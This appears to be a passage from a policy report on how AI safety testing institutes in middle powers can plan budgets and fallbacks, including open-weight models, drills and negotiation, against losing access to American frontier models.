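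The average also obscures how large a rare loss can be. The 17 days for a complete cut-off is the average of nineteen years with no loss and one with 342 days lost. The formula treats every day as equally valuable, although some days matter more than others. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model, so the institute's early access to OpenAI's models had resumed by then. Any interruption covering those four days would have prevented the test, while one of the same length a month later might have done little harm.

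### Why two American suppliers are weak insurance

Suppose each of two suppliers has a 20% chance of being unavailable when a testing body needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are unavailable is 20% of 20%, or 4%.

Suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from government action that stops both suppliers at once. In the other 85% of cases, each supplier fails for its own reasons 5.9% of the time, which keeps its total risk at 20%. The chance of losing both is then 15% plus 85% of 5.9% of 5.9%, or 15.3%, which is almost four times what it would be if the two failed independently.

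| Suppliers | Chance of losing all: independent failures | Chance of losing all: 15 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 15.3% |
| Three | 0.8% | 15.0% |

A third American supplier would hardly help. A stored open-weight model would help much more, because American officials can't switch it off. If it had a 5% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, adding it would reduce the chance of having no usable model from 15.3% to 0.8%. The 15 points of shared risk are a guess, but even with only five, the chance of losing both suppliers would be 7.4%, nearly double what it would be if their risks were independent.

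Events in 2026 support the idea of a shared cause. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request while Anthropic's were offline, and the September request went to both companies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers of several large cloud platforms lost access to Anthropic's models at the same time in June.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model run on computers in the country. In practice, the second government would be China's. Merchant rules out Chinese models for Australia's most sensitive uses, and Chatham House warns that a state buying from American, Chinese and European providers may make all of them suspicious. A testing body has an easier choice than a ministry, because it can run downloaded Chinese weights on an isolated machine and already needs to test them as a possible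 threat.

Even suppliers under different governments mainly protect the models that testers use as tools, since no other company can provide Mythos 5 for testing.

### Two invented budgets

Norland and Estria are invented middle powers that depend on American developers. Norland spends $20 million a year on AI testing and tests products only after their release, through customer accounts. Estria spends $150 million a year and has pre-release access like AISI's.

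Norland has no early access to lose, so an informal request like September's would barely affect it. It can expect to lose about 28 days of testing a year, and Estria about 48. A day of testing costs Norland about $55,000 and Estria about $411,000, so each year they pay roughly $1.6 million and $20 million for testing they can't do. These figures are upper limits on the money wasted, since staff can do other work during an interruption. They don't include the harm a missed finding might cause, which could be much larger.

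*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) gives a general rule for dividing a national AI budget so that the last dollar spent on each use brings the same benefit. In their model, spending x on one use yields a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the money is used. If a is 0.5 and x is in millions of dollars, the first million brings 39% of full capacity, the second adds 24 percentage points and the third adds 14. Some uses also depend on each other. For example, a testing body gets little benefit from computers without people who can run them.

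| Yearly spending | Norland | Estria |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | $14.0m (40 people) | $87.5m (250 people) |
| Computing and model fees | $1.5m | $15.0m |
| Open-weight models, with computers and operators | $2.0m | $8.0m |
| Hosting closed models | None | $20.0m, on conditions |
| Escrow | None | $2.0m |
| Negotiators and lawyers | $0.7m (2 people) | $3.5m (10 people) |
| Outside contracts and partner tests | $0.8m | $9.0m |
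| Reserve for interruptions | $1.0m | $5.0m |
| Total | $20.0m | $150.0m |

Norland should specialise, because forty people can't repeat everything AISI does. They can test how models behave in Norland's language and how safely its hospitals and power companies use them. To run the open-weight models, Norland would buy 64 processors, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, for about $2–3 million every four years. Its two negotiators should try to get Norland's institute onto the list of exempt testers in a larger ally's agreement with Washington. Exemption from an order like June's would save about nine days of testing a year, worth roughly $500,000, so a bigger negotiating team would be hard to justify by that saving alone.

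Estria has more to gain from negotiation. If an agreement limited an American head start to five working days, Estria would lose 3.5 days of testing to an informal request instead of 20. The 16.5 days saved are worth about $6.8 million a year, almost twice the cost of Estria's ten negotiators. The spending therefore pays for itself if the negotiators have a slightly better than even chance of success.

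Hosting looks much worse as insurance. A hosted copy would save about nine days of testing a year, worth $3.6 million, for $20 million. This assumes that it would save half the testing lost to an export order and a quarter of that lost in a complete cut-off, when the copy would soon be out of date. Estria should pay for hosting only if developers also allow tests that it cannot run otherwise, such as examining a model's internals or running attacks with no connection to the internet. Otherwise, Estria could hire 57 more testers with the same money.

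Both states keep a reserve because an interruption creates sudden costs, such as renting more computers or paying a partner to run tests. Chatham House recommends that governments reserve funding and negotiate alternative partnerships before they need them.

### A yearly two-week drill

A testing body can check how well its fallback works by switching off its access to foreign models for two weeks each year. The director should choose dates away from any expected launch and tell staff only that a drill will happen during the quarter.

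1. **Record a baseline.** In the week before, run a fixed set of tasks on each main model and save the scores and costs.
2. **Switch off access without warning.** Block all models from one host state at the body's own network, including those that grade transcripts or help staff write code. In alternate years, block that state's cloud services and download sites too.
3. **Log every test.** Record whether it continued, continued in a weaker form or stopped, and how many hours passed before the fallback gave a first valid result. The director can exempt an urgent test but should record that as a failure of the fallback.
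4. **Restore access and time the restart.** Repeat the baseline tasks. A test has restarted only when its scores match the earlier ones, or when staff can explain the difference.
5. **Correct the plan.** Replace the guessed shares in the formula with the measured ones, and give each failure an owner and a date for fixing it.

If the drill stopped 94% of testing for 14 days, staff would lose 13 days of work, more than a quarter of Estria's expected yearly loss. They can reduce this loss by saving open-weight tests and tool repairs for those weeks. A large institute could also run the drill with one team at a time, though it might then overlook services that all the teams share.

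Several signs suggest that a fallback exists only on paper:

- Nobody can say when it last produced a result.
- The plan lists an open-weight model, but the institute has only a download link, or no computers large enough to run the model.
- One person knows how to start it.
- The fallback runs on the institute's own machines, but staff log in through an American cloud service.
- The agreement with a partner institute names no tests, contact person or response time.
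- No lawyer has checked that the model's licence allows government testing.
- Staff have never compared the fallback's scores with those of the model it replaces.

### Whether to build a national frontier model

A state that trained its own frontier model could keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decided. Its testing body would have every training snapshot and could talk to the engineers who built the model. The AI Security Institute gets privileged access to companies' development approaches through collaborations, but the companies can end them. People who have trained a large model may also be better at spotting faults in someone else's. The model might also help the state in negotiations, as Britain's weapons programme did in the 1950s.

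Supporters can also point to falling costs. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that reproducing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. They also report signs that growth in frontier computing is slowing as power, money and data run short, which would make catching up easier. A group of British companies plans to release an open-weight national model in late 2026, trained on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. Merchant describes an Australian proposal to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". Several countries could share the cost, and Chatham House compares such proposals to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries formed to compete with larger rivals.

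Costs at the frontier are much higher. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25–35 times as much. Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for developing frontier AI, which is not directly comparable with the cost of one training run. Australia's proposed A$5 billion would be small beside that estimate.

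Merchant argues that a state's own model meets no strategic need if it is behind the frontier, because buying access to foreign models is cheaper while they are available, and the state's model is too weak to replace them if access is lost. This claim is too strong for testing, where a weaker model is still useful for training staff and developing methods. However, open-weight models already serve those purposes for a few million dollars a year.

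Leicht also objects on political grounds that national projects fail slowly. A government that has put hundreds of millions into a developer has reasons to wait another year rather than admit a mistake, and it may neglect import agreements in the meantime. It may also push hospitals and ministries to use the national product even when a foreign one is better. Leicht would give national developers limited support, as long as it doesn't displace imports.

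The Australian proposal would cost up to A$1 billion a year, more than 130 times the budget of the Australian AI Safety Institute and over seven times AISI's. That money could be spent in other ways. Woodward and Rogoyski think that improving the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly provides more protection today than training models does. They also cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI, rather than by failing to build it.

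For safety testing, the case against building a national frontier model is clearly stronger than the case for it. The model would cost at least ten times as much as Estria's whole programme, and testing it would not show how the American models in Estria's hospitals behave. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language is better value, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost in single-digit millions. If a government decides to train a frontier model for industrial or military reasons, its testing body should ask for places on the training team and a copy of every snapshot.
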